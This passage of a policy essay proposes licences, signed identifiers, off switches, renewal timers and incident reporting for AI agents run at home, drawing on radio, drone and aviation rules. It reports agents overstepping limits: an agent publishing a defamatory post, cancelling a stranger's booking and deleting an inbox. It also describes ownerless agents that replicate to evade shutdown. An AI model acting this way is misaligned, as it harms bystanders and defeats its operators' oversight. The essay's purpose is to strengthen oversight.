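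Many drones that were broadcasting their identity still broke the height limit. ASSURE placed receivers at several sites and recorded the maximum height of 6,037 flights by such drones. At least 781 (12.9%) reached 500 feet or more, although the normal limit is 400. A few may have had permission or been near tall buildings. The receivers had a range of about ten miles or less and there was no national network of them, so pilots had little reason to expect anyone to be listening.

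### Licensed laboratories in Germany

Germany licenses the place where genetic engineering happens. Under its Genetic Engineering Act, people may alter organisms only in an approved facility, with a qualified project leader and a biosafety officer. The facility must notify the state authority of work in the lowest risk class and get a full permit for the most dangerous work.

The law has no exception for hobbyists, so it applies to home biology. A person can extract DNA from fruit in their kitchen but cannot add a gene to bacteria there. They could apply to have a spare room approved, but few households could provide the required staff. In practice, anyone who wants to do this work has to find a licensed lab that will let them in.

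In January 2017 a federal agency warned people who had ordered gene-editing kits by post that they could be fined up to €50,000 for using them outside a licensed facility. Later that year Bavarian officials tested some imported kits and found bacteria that could cause disease. These cases show that authorities can enforce the law to some extent by checking parcels and suppliers, without entering homes. There is little public evidence about how many people ignore the law.

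A premises licence would work poorly for agents. Genetic engineering needs equipment, supplies and living material in one place, whereas an operator can copy an agent to a rented server abroad within minutes. The German approach also burdens harmless hobbyists most, because it bars simple home experiments that most US amateurs may do freely.

### What separates the schemes that held

| Scheme | What people must do | What they lose without it | How others notice a breach |
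|---|---|---|---|
| US amateur radio | Pass a supervised exam, pay about $50 | Contact with other amateurs | Interference; a signal that others can trace |
| US citizens' band | Fill in a form, pay $4 | Almost nothing | Interference, but from too many stations to trace |
| US recreational drones | Register, take a free test, broadcast an identity | Almost nothing | A broadcast, if the drone has the equipment and someone is listening |
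| German genetic engineering | Work in an approved facility | Access to labs and some supplies | Inspections of labs and checks on parcels |

The amateur radio licence lasted largely because other people withheld something from those who lacked it. A CB user without a licence could still talk to everyone on the channel, and an owner can still fly an unregistered drone. The ability to detect a transmitter does not explain the difference between amateur radio and CB, because both give off signals.

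The administrative workload mattered too. Volunteers run the amateur exams, and the exam limits the intake to a number they can handle, whereas the FCC had to process every CB form itself. But an exam can only limit the intake if people who skip it miss out on something, because otherwise they will carry on without a licence.

Licensing amateur radio also has a legal advantage over licensing agents. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld radio licensing against a free-speech challenge because there are too few frequencies for everyone to broadcast at once. The web has no such limit. If a US law required a licence before a person's agent could publish anything, a court might well treat it as an unconstitutional restriction on speech. Rules about spending money or using other people's systems would be easier to defend.

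### A possible licence for agent operators

Most people should not need a licence to run an agent. They would not need one if the agent only reads public information and reports to its owner, however long it runs, or if the owner approves every action that affects someone else. For other agents, three things could trigger the requirement.

| | No licence | Basic licence | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
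| Longest unattended operation | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| Spending without approval | None | Up to $200 a month | Over $200 a month |
| Agents dealing with outsiders | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |

Crossing any one of these lines would be enough, though the exact numbers are open to argument. Unattended time matters because nobody can correct an agent they are not watching. A spending limit restricts how much help an agent can buy, such as servers or advertising, and payment firms can check it. A limit on the number of agents addresses Scott Shambaugh's worry about large-scale defamation. A harness can start and stop many short-lived helpers, so it would be better to count the accounts they use to reach outsiders.

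The triggers for needing a licence should depend on what the operator's settings allow the agent to do. If they depended on what the agent had already done, operators would learn that they needed a licence only after the agent had done something risky. The drawback is that OpenClaw's default settings would put many beginners over the first threshold as soon as they connected a messaging account, unless the developers added a 24-hour timer.

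These rules would have covered the MJ Rathbun agent, which was active for 59 hours and posted through its own accounts. They might not have covered Andrew's gym agent, which spent nothing and was responding to his requests. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover it would also cover a huge number of people whose agents make ordinary bookings.

The written test could have 30 questions from a public list of 300, and a pass mark of 24. It would cover permission settings, instructions planted in emails and web pages, software updates, other sites' rules and the operator's legal duties. One question might ask what an operator should do first after finding that the agent has logged in with somebody else's password. The correct answer would be to stop the agent, keep the log and tell the system's owner. Because the list is public, some people would memorise the answers, as they do for amateur radio.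 This matters less when the answers are the rules that the operator needs to remember.

Candidates should also take a practical test in which they stop their own agent from another device and cut off its access to an account. Summer Yue could not stop the inbox-deleting agent from her phone, and many operators have probably never tried to stop theirs that way.

Someone would have to supervise both tests, because otherwise the agent could take the written one for its owner. The need for examiners would limit how fast the scheme could grow. If three examiners handled ten candidates per session, 100,000 candidates a year would need 10,000 sessions, which about 2,500 volunteers could staff by each working once a month. That seems achievable for a popular open-source community. At the rate of CB applications in 1976, the scheme would need 180,000 volunteers. If demand grew that fast, a short lesson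 like the drone test would be more realistic, although it would not prove that the person had learned anything.

In return, licensed operators could get labelled agent accounts on participating websites, with higher limits than ordinary accounts and direct connections designed for software. An association could add liability insurance. The licence should last two years, because advice about agents goes out of date much faster than advice about radio. The licensing body could order a retest after a careless mistake, suspend an operator who ignored complaints and, in serious cases, revoke the licence after a hearing.

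The register of agent operators would need more privacy than the FCC's amateur radio register, which normally shows a licensee's name and postal address to anyone. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, offers a better starting point with its downloadable list of call signs and their status (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). A website owner checking an agent operator needs to know only that the licence is valid and where to send a complaint.

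### One hobbyist's application

Suppose Helen, a retired teacher who restores old cameras, runs an agent on her gaming computer with an open-weight model. She needs no licence to have it search an online marketplace for parts every night and leave her a list.

Helen then wants the agent to write to sellers and buy parts costing less than $40 while she is away for five days. This exceeds the thresholds for unattended time and spending, so the harness shows a notice about the licence when she changes the settings. She could avoid needing the licence by approving each message and purchase from her phone, but she would rather not do that on holiday.

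She studies the public questions for two evenings and books a video session. She gets 27 of the 30 questions right. In the practical test she stops the agent from her phone, but a scheduled task restarts it a minute later. The examiners explain the problem, and she turns off the schedule and passes on her second try. Failing the first time may be the most useful part of the process, because she would otherwise have discovered the fault during an emergency.

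Helen pays $35 and receives a licence number. She enters it on the marketplace, which gives the agent a labelled account that can send 50 messages a day, more than a new personal account can. Her payment firm sets a monthly limit of $200.

Three months later the agent misunderstands a seller's reply and sends the same question 30 times. The seller complains through the label on the account. Helen stops the agent, apologises and limits it to two messages per seller, and the licensing body records a warning. If she had ignored the complaint, the body could have suspended her licence and the marketplace would have closed the agent's account. The agent could still have run on her computer and searched public listings, because a suspension affects only what outside businesses allow.

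Helen could also have taken the easier option of skipping the test and letting the agent use her personal account, where its activity would have looked much like an enthusiastic camera collector's.

### Silent downloads, and platforms as gatekeepers

The main reason to doubt that a licence could work is that a person can download a model without permission and run it without any outward sign. A radio operator cannot transmit without producing a signal that others can trace. If people can run an agent undetected, those who apply for a licence will mostly be the ones who least need supervision.

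Supporters of licensing can reply that nobody needs to detect the model. An agent that affects other people has to act through email, shops, code repositories or payment firms, and these services could admit only agents whose operators hold a licence. This would copy what seems to matter most in amateur radio, which is that others withhold something from unlicensed operators. It would also avoid monitoring inside people's homes.

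Asking for an operator's licence would work where an agent needs something that an ordinary account does not offer. Someone who wants to send thousands of messages, or connect directly to a shop's ordering system, already has to ask the business for access. Adding a licence number to that request would be simple, and it would give the business a contact for complaints and some evidence that the operator can stop the agent.

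It is much weaker where an agent can work through a personal account, as Perplexity's shopping assistant did on Amazon. To keep out every unlicensed agent, a website would have to make every user prove that a human was at the keyboard. That would burden millions of people who do not run agents, and operators could still log in themselves and then hand over to the software.

Licensing agents could also repeat the CB mistake. A licensed agent carries a label, so websites can easily limit or ban it, while an unlicensed agent passes as a person. If websites treat labelled agents worse than people, sensible operators will avoid the label. Platforms would therefore have to give licensed agents better access than ordinary accounts get, and some have commercial reasons to do the opposite. A law could require platforms to admit licensed agents, but it would need to exempt small websites and volunteer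 projects such as matplotlib, whose maintainers had good reasons to insist on human contributors.

A licence that depends on platforms would therefore work best against large-scale activity, such as bulk messaging or one person running dozens of agents, and much less well against the harms documented in 2026, which mostly involved a single agent taking very few actions. The Rathbun agent attacked Shambaugh with one blog post, and Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's booking with one request.

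For this reason, a compulsory licence for everyone who runs an agent at home seems to offer too little benefit to justify the burden. Many operators would ignore the requirement, as CB users did, and most of the burden would fall on the careful ones. A voluntary licence that brings real privileges has better prospects, because it could be useful without reaching everyone. Its supporters would first have to persuade a few large platforms to offer those privileges, since otherwise an operator like Helen has little reason to take the test.

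## Identifying an agent and being able to stop it

Besides requiring a licence, US amateur radio rules require a transmitting station to identify itself and to have a licensed person in control. Both duties could apply to AI agents, whether or not their operators need a licence.

### The call sign and the ten-minute rule

Under section 97.119 of the FCC's rules, an amateur station must send its call sign at the end of each communication, and at least every ten minutes during a long one. This is meant to make the source of a transmission clear to whoever receives it, according to *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules. The rules also forbid unidentified transmissions and using someone else's call sign.

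A listener who hears a call sign can look up the licensee in the FCC's database. The rules make a sensible exception for people who send signals only to their own radio-controlled model craft. They don't have to transmit their call sign if a label on the transmitter shows it with their name and address. An agent that only sorts its owner's files should get a similar exception, because no outsider receives anything from it.

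A radio call sign is easy to fake because anyone can say someone else's into a microphone. Web engineers are now developing an identifier for agents that is much harder to fake but reveals less about the person responsible.

### One signed request, from agent to website

Websites usually recognise an automated visitor by the name the program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a company that rents servers to many customers. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to each request. The sender creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it was made with that private key.

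*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Suppose Helen, the retired teacher whose agent buys camera parts, adopts their system.

1. Helen's software creates the two keys and publishes the public key at a web address. That address is the agent's identifier.
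2. The agent requests a listing from the marketplace. The software signs the marketplace's domain name, the agent's identifier, and the times at which the signature starts and expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
3. The marketplace fetches the public key from the address in the request and keeps a copy for later visits.
4. It checks the signature and the expiry time. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the marketplace cannot get the key, "unverified".
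5. The marketplace applies its own policy, which may be to admit the identifier, limit it or block it.

A verified signature shows the marketplace that someone with Helen's private key signed the request and that this is the same visitor as last week. It does not show who Helen is, whether the agent is harmless or whether she authorised the purchase.

The basic signature also does not cover the text of any message. If the agent sent a seller an abusive note, the signature would not prove what the note said. Someone who intercepted the signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. The draft makes signing the content and the exact page optional, but a site that wants to use signatures as evidence in complaints should require both.

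Most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a machine, a human or someone trying to hide. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe the same limit inside companies, where identity checks work only on agents that present themselves and ungoverned agents are the least likely to do so.

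A website can still protect people from unidentified agents. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services and businesses to check an agent's signature and its owner's permission when the agent supplies them, and to put limits on the action itself, including spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible, a receipt and a way to undo the action. In the gym case, asking the customer at the top of the waiting list to confirm the cancellation would have prevented the harm without anyone identifying Andrew's agent.

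So far, few agents sign their requests. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta began signing some requests from its hosted Muse agent around 12 October, but few of the agent's requests carried a signature by the end of that month. People who run agents at home have even less reason to sign requests until websites offer something in return.

### Linking the identifier to a person

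Helen could abandon her web address after a complaint and publish a new key at a new one the same afternoon. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest visitors who want sites to recognise them. A signature can work like a call sign only if someone knows who holds each identifier.

An association of operators could let a marketplace identify an agent without learning its operator's name. The association would check each member's identity once and publish their public keys at numbered addresses on its own website, which the draft's rules appear to allow. The marketplace would see only "member 4821" and could block that number or send it a complaint. The association would release a member's name only under a court order, and would refuse a second number to a member it had expelled.

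Companies that host agents have a similar problem because many customers share one agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites can see the intermediary but not the user behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one solution, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code that software computes from other data, such as an account number, and that is hard to reverse. An agent run at home has no company to supply this ID, so an association would have to supply it.

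A personhood credential would protect privacy better. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks once that someone is a real person and puts a credential on their device. The device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. It can also create a different pseudonym for each site, so a site can recognise a returning visitor but two sites cannot match their records.

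The drawback is that a victim learns only that some person is responsible. The issuer could keep a way to reveal that person's name, but people would then have to trust it not to misuse that power. Some people would also lend or sell their credentials.

Cloudflare is developing a protocol called PACT, which Google, Shopify and browser makers support (Montti, 2026, *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*). It is meant to verify legitimate visits by both humans and agents (Collins, 2026, *Keeping the internet authentic*). Its effect on home operators will depend largely on whether an agent without a company behind it can qualify.

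### Privacy, forgery and cost

A permanent identifier would let websites track an agent's owner. If Helen's agent showed the same identifier to a marketplace, a newspaper and a medical forum, the three could combine their records. Meunier and Major warn about keys tied to one individual and suggest keys that represent a role or a company instead. That doesn't fit well with an agent run at home, which usually serves one person. A better compromise may be to require an identifier only when an agent posts, buys, sends a message or changes something, and to let it read public pages without one.

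Signatures are hard to forge, but people can steal keys, and badly configured agents have already leaked many of them. The draft provides no way to revoke a key. Helen could remove a stolen key from her web address, but each site would keep accepting it until the site's saved copy expired, which would be after one day under the settings in the draft's sample file. A signature should therefore count as strong evidence of who is responsible, but the operator should be able to rebut it.

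Operators would have little work to do if the harness created and published the keys automatically. Websites would have more, because they would have to fetch keys and check signatures. Many small sites would probably leave this to a firm like Cloudflare, which could give a few companies a lot of influence over whose agents can use the web. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest here. In August it announced wallets and optional identities for agents (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). An open standard would reduce this dependence, but Reid and colleagues still list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

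### Ball's proposal, and agents with no owner

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, proposed in a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that every agent have a persistent, unique identifier, much as Americans keep one Social Security number for life. Human users would need identifiers too. Ball thinks that when an agent orders a product or contacts a business, the other party should be able to see whose agent it is, and that the law should require this in many cases.

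Ball would protect people's anonymous speech. A website could confirm that a human had opened an account without learning who it was. Ball would not extend this anonymity to people renting large amounts of computing power or ordering synthetic DNA.

The proposal treats agents without a human owner separately. Ball calls them "self-sovereign", a term from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which defines such an agent as one that can acquire the resources it needs to keep running without ongoing human participation. The paper describes four levels.

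1. A person supplies the computer and accounts, and can end the agent by switching it off or withdrawing its access.
2. The agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but the company hosting it can still shut it down.
3. The agent copies itself to new servers faster than people can remove the copies.
4. The agent also rewrites its own methods and code when conditions change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its total cost over the same period, including the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so they show only that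 breaking even is conceivable. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

An ordinary agent run at home is at the first level, so a forgotten agent is a more immediate concern for home operators than one that funds itself.

Some people have deliberately built agents that they cannot shut down alone. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes such agents on Spore.fun, a platform where they issue digital tokens to raise money and can create new agents. Hu and Rong argue that responsibility for these agents spreads across designers, infrastructure providers and investors, so the usual forms of oversight stop working.

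Ball opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents. Ball thinks a ban would not prevent them, because they are inevitable, but would exclude them from lawful work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. Ball would let lawful agents trade, but would blacklist those that commit crimes and freeze their assets. Ownerless agents would also face extra restrictions on buying property or operating physical machinery.

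This argument is fairly persuasive about ownerless agents that already exist, because businesses will need a way to tell the harmful ones from the rest. It is weaker as a reason to let people launch them. Ball has met people who intend to release such agents, and accepts that doing so may one day be a crime. The threat of prosecution could deter some of these people, even if the law could not stop an agent already running.

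A separate category also creates a loophole, because a person could declare their agent ownerless to avoid paying for the harm it causes. The law could close this loophole by treating whoever launched the agent as its owner until another person accepts responsibility. Ball's condition that nobody can rent large amounts of computing power anonymously would also help. An ownerless agent that needed that much would have to find a person to rent it, and that person would be an obvious one to hold responsible.

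Ball also considers attaching identifiers to models, so that serious misconduct by one ownerless agent could lead to a ban on all ownerless agents using the same model. This would work poorly for open-weight models because one person's altered copy could count against everyone using the original, and a website cannot easily check which model produced a request. An identifier tied to the operator makes more sense.

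### Who controls a station that runs itself

The second radio duty is to have a control operator whenever an amateur station transmits. The control operator must be a person with a licence. If the operator is not the station's licensee, both are equally responsible for the station's proper operation.

Section 97.109 allows three kinds of control. Under local control the operator works the radio directly, and under remote control they work it through a link, but in both cases they must be at the controls. Under automatic control the operator can be elsewhere, but only certain stations qualify, such as repeaters, which relay other stations' signals. The operator must still ensure that the station works properly. If an FCC regional director notifies them that the station is causing harmful interference, they must stop automatic control and can't resume it until the director approves.

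Some automatic stations that send data can transmit freely on certain frequencies, but on most others they can only answer a station that a person is controlling. A similar setting for agents would let an unattended agent reply to people but not contact strangers first. It would also keep two unattended agents from answering each other indefinitely. With this setting, the MJ Rathbun agent could not have submitted code to strangers' projects while its operator was away. The drawback is that Helen's agent could not write to sellers during her holiday, so it might be good to let unattended agents contact strangers only if their operators are licensed.

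Section 97.213 requires a station that a person controls from a distance to be able to limit its transmission to three minutes if the control link malfunctions, so the station stops even if nobody notices the fault. The limit does not apply to stations under automatic control.

Amateur satellites have a stricter requirement because nobody can visit one to switch it off. Their operators must be able to stop transmissions by remote command whenever the FCC orders it. The same rule for agents would prohibit launching one that nobody can stop, such as those on Spore.fun. This would be narrower than a ban on self-funding agents, since an agent could still pay its own bills if a person could shut it down.

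### Turning the radio rules into settings

| Radio rule | Possible setting for an agent |
|---|---|
| The control operator remains responsible under automatic control | Unattended work stops after 24 hours unless a person renews it |
| A remotely controlled station stops within three minutes if the link fails | The agent stops contacting outsiders 15 minutes after losing the connection that carries the stop command |
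| An automatic beacon may transmit with no more than 100 watts | The agent has daily limits on spending and messages |
| A licensee must keep a working email address on file, or risk losing the licence | Every outside account shows an address where the operator receives complaints |
| A satellite must be able to stop on command | The operator tests the off switch every month from another device |

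The off switch should stop an agent before its next action, without waiting for the task to end. The control system that Oswal and Cadeddu built for companies checks the switch every time an agent requests an action. They note that this check must be fast because operators hesitate to use a slow switch. A home test could repeat the practical part of the proposed licence test without using the agent's own computer.

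Spending and message limits restrict how much an agent does but do not check whether an action is right. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) makes this distinction and proposes requiring an agent to collect proof from independent sources before a high-risk action. Each proof expires, so the agent cannot rely on an old check. This would be too elaborate for most home use, but a renewal timer applies the same principle of expiry to supervision by limiting how old the operator's last check can be.

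### A timer with numbers

Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes, and a fault makes it send an unwanted message to a stranger each time, or 48 a day. In the worst case, the fault begins just after the operator has checked the agent. The agent can therefore send at most 48 unwanted messages times the number of days until the next check or automatic stop.

The table compares a 24-hour timer with six days of inattention, which is how long the MJ Rathbun agent kept running after its attack.

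| | 24-hour timer | Six-day lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time the fault can continue | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| Unwanted messages with no limit | 48 | 288 |
| Unwanted messages with a limit of 10 a day | 10 | 60 |
| Unwanted spending with a limit of $15 a day | $15 | $90 |

If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between checks, its average duration is half the maximum, or 12 hours with the timer and 72 without it. The timer cuts both the average and the maximum to a sixth. Adding the message limit reduces the worst case from 288 messages to 10.

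The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. A timer does little about harm from a single action, such as cancelling a stranger's gym booking. The calculation also assumes that the operator would notice the fault when renewing, but someone who taps "continue" without reading would miss it and restart the timer. The renewal screen should therefore list the strangers the agent contacted, the money it spent and any complaints it received. At one minute a day, reading this would take about six hours a year.

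Stopping an agent can also cause harm, for example if the agent reminds its owner to take medicine and the owner is in hospital. When the timer expires, the harness should block purchases, messages to outsiders and changes to other people's property, but still allow the agent to read and to notify its owner. Renewing the timer should require confirmation from the owner's phone, because a timer the agent can renew on its own provides no supervision.

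### Why the defaults matter most for careless operators

Default settings matter most for operators who install a harness, connect their email and never open the settings page. Careful operators may set limits unprompted, and those who intend harm will not want them. A timer that is on by default protects strangers when an operator is inattentive.

Harness makers may be reluctant to add a timer that stops an agent every day until its owner responds, because it makes the program less convenient and users can easily switch to a rival. If OpenClaw and Hermes Agent adopted the same timer together, neither would lose users to the other over it. They could also make it less annoying by applying it only to agents that can contact outsiders or spend money.

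A determined owner can remove any of these limits, because they control the computer and its software. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside an agent's own process the weakest kind because the people who run the agent can also change the checks. Limits that an outside business enforces are harder to remove. Helen's payment firm can refuse a purchase above her monthly limit even if somebody has changed every setting on her computer, and an email provider can cap how many messages her account sends.

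## Reporting incidents without punishing the reporter

Harness makers can set sensible limits only if they know how agents go wrong. Operators are often the first to see a failure in the logs, but they have little reason to report it. A reporting system is meant to change that. It has to receive reports, protect the people who send them, classify what happened, look for patterns across reports, and warn the people who can act.

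The crash of TWA Flight 514 shows what can happen without that last step. On 1 December 1974, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

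### How pilots report their own mistakes

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it because NASA, unlike the FAA, can't punish pilots. Anyone can file a report. Airline crews send most of them, but private pilots file as individuals, so ASRS is a better model for home operators than a system built for companies. ASRS added a form for drone operators in 2021.

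Suppose a private pilot misreads a chart and enters airspace without permission.

1. The pilot describes the event on a form, online or by post. An identification strip on the form holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. An analyst with experience in aviation reads the report and can contact the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analyst also deletes anything in the report that could identify the pilot or other people.
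4. If the report points to a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it. Selected reports go into a public database and a monthly newsletter.

According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA will not release a report that could identify anyone, the FAA will not ask for one, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish people. The two exceptions are reports of crimes, which NASA passes to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents, which it passes to the crash investigators. The names stay attached in both cases.

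The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
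- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip proves the date of the report. The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so anyone the pilot has harmed can still sue.

A pilot who once filed a report explains in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom* that this arrangement made ASRS a credible place to tell the truth. The number of reports suggests that many others agree. Wiles gives a figure of 100,000 a year in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, and the monthly average of 11,000 in ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) implies about 130,000. In February 2026 ASRS received 8,846 reports, of which 1,418 (16%) came from general aviation, the category that includes private flying. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

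NASA credits reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with contributing to several safety rules, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments. It also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for ASRS therefore rests on its influence and on pilots' continued willingness to use it. These are good evidence that protecting reporters from punishment works, but weaker evidence that the system saves lives.

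### What community biology and amateur radio have

Community biology appears to have no shared system for reporting accidents and near misses. Its safeguards, such as project reviews and checks on materials, mostly apply before an experiment begins.

Professional laboratories in the United States have a similar gap. In 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* called for a national database of incidents and near misses like the one in aviation, but reported that many institutions were reluctant to share this information. In 2023, *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that even labs handling the most dangerous pathogens and toxins still had no anonymous, non-punitive reporting system. Canada has required licensed labs to report incidents since the end of 2015, as *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* describes, but this works only if the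 government knows which labs exist.

Without such a system, one community lab can repeat another's mistake, as TWA's crew did, and the movement's safety record remains hard to judge. A small group could start fixing this with few resources. *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine* describes a simple system that an academic department of about 100 people set up for itself.

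In amateur radio, a listener can report interference to the FCC, and volunteer monitors send notices to operators who break the rules. Both address someone else's conduct and are meant to stop it. Amateurs seem to have no protected channel for reporting their own errors. This probably matters little for interference, which others soon notice, but more for accidents such as an antenna touching a power line, which may produce no complaint.

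A stranger will notice if an agent run at home publishes an abusive post, but only the operator may know if it almost deletes a shared folder.

### Where an operator or victim can report in 2026

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting reports about AI from the public. The table compares the main reporting channels that could be relevant to an agent run at home, including one that has only been proposed in a bill.

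| Channel | Who may file | About what | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm, with a published source | The person filing can stay anonymous |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; software collects news stories | Actual or possible harm | None |
| California's SB 53 channel | AI developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Confidentiality, but no immunity |
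| Secure AI Development Act (proposed) | Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers | Safety and security incidents | Confidentiality, but no immunity |
| OpenClaw's security reports | Anyone, though the project prefers experienced researchers | Flaws in the software | The maintainers cannot grant immunity |

The AI Incident Database is the most useful of these for a victim. Its entry on the MJ Rathbun attack, *Incident 1373*, collects six documents, four of them Shambaugh's own posts. The entry lists OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers, and both the unknown operator and the agent itself as alleged deployers. It names Shambaugh, other open-source maintainers and matplotlib's users among those harmed.

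Listing the agent as a deployer is a mistake under the database's current rules, which define a deployer as the person or organisation that chose, authorised or used the system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Naming Moltbook as a developer is also doubtful, since it is a social network the agent had visited. Researchers use these labels to count who was responsible.

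The database is less suited to an operator who wants to admit a mistake. Its submission form has a field for the web address of a source, so the operator would first have to publish an account somewhere. The database also excludes many near misses. Under the guide, an event normally counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot. If an approval prompt had stopped Andrew's agent from cancelling a stranger's gym booking, the event would usually not qualify, because the prompt is a built-in safeguard. Other operators would still benefit from knowing which prompts catch such errors.

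The AI Incident Database also does not protect an operator who speaks publicly. Its entry on Summer Yue's inbox names Yue as both a deployer and a harmed party. The entry does include a useful lesson. The agent lost Yue's instruction to ask for approval when its harness shortened a long conversation to fit the model, a process called "context compaction". But the database dates the incident to 23 February and created the entry on 18 June, almost four months later (AI Incident Database, 2026). An urgent warning would need to travel much faster. The delay is understandable because few people do the work. The database's *About* page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors together.

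The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and pick out between 10 and 30 incidents or hazards, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In September 2025 it was still developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves. Automatic sorting can also group together incidents with different causes. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) covers both deleted emails and the ClawJacked browser security flaw in a single entry, although an agent's error caused the deletions and a software update could fix the flaw.

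California's channel is official, but it covers much more serious events. *SB 53*, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of such a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither the Rathbun attack nor the gym booking was nearly that serious. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which probably excludes models that can run on a gaming computer.

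A report to California needs only a date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model, according to Counsel Stack. Members of the public can submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But reports from companies and their employees go to legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed, and are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Other operators may therefore learn little from them. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

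Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act looks closer to the aviation model, and *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes it that way. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, set up voluntary reporting and a public database within a year. Its text (U.S. Senate, *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, 2026) protects reports from disclosure and requires NIST to anonymise the people affected unless they consent to being named. Unlike the aviation model, the bill does not waive penalties for people who report incidents. Its liability shield covers only companies and others that share intelligence about foreign threats.

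The bill also doesn't list private individuals among those who may file, so a home operator might have to go through a civil society group. It defines a safety incident as an event that materially raises the danger to life, health, property or the environment, which doesn't obviously cover damage to a maintainer's reputation. A separate House bill would create a voluntary NIST programme for AI flaws and failures (House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June.

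Industry has proposed its own exchange, SAFE, which also follows the aviation example. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the harness to a flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. The comparison suits home use, where the harness may hold the only full record. But SAFE has no formal safe harbour (a promise not to punish people for what they disclose in good faith). Its backers hope the security industry's habit of sharing information will be enough. Companies that deal with one another every week may share on that basis, but a hobbyist has no such relationships.

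Operators can also report incidents to the people who maintain their harness. A copy of OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that use prompt injection alone, gateways left open to the internet, and uses the documentation advises against. This is reasonable for volunteers who need to find bugs in their own code and who say they receive many AI-generated findings. But these exclusions cover much of the neglect and some of the takeovers that operators experience.

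### A report form for a home operator

A better service would accept reports of near misses and not require a published source. The one-page form below has answers from Helen, the retired teacher whose agent sent a seller the same question 30 times.

| Question | Helen's answer |
|---|---|
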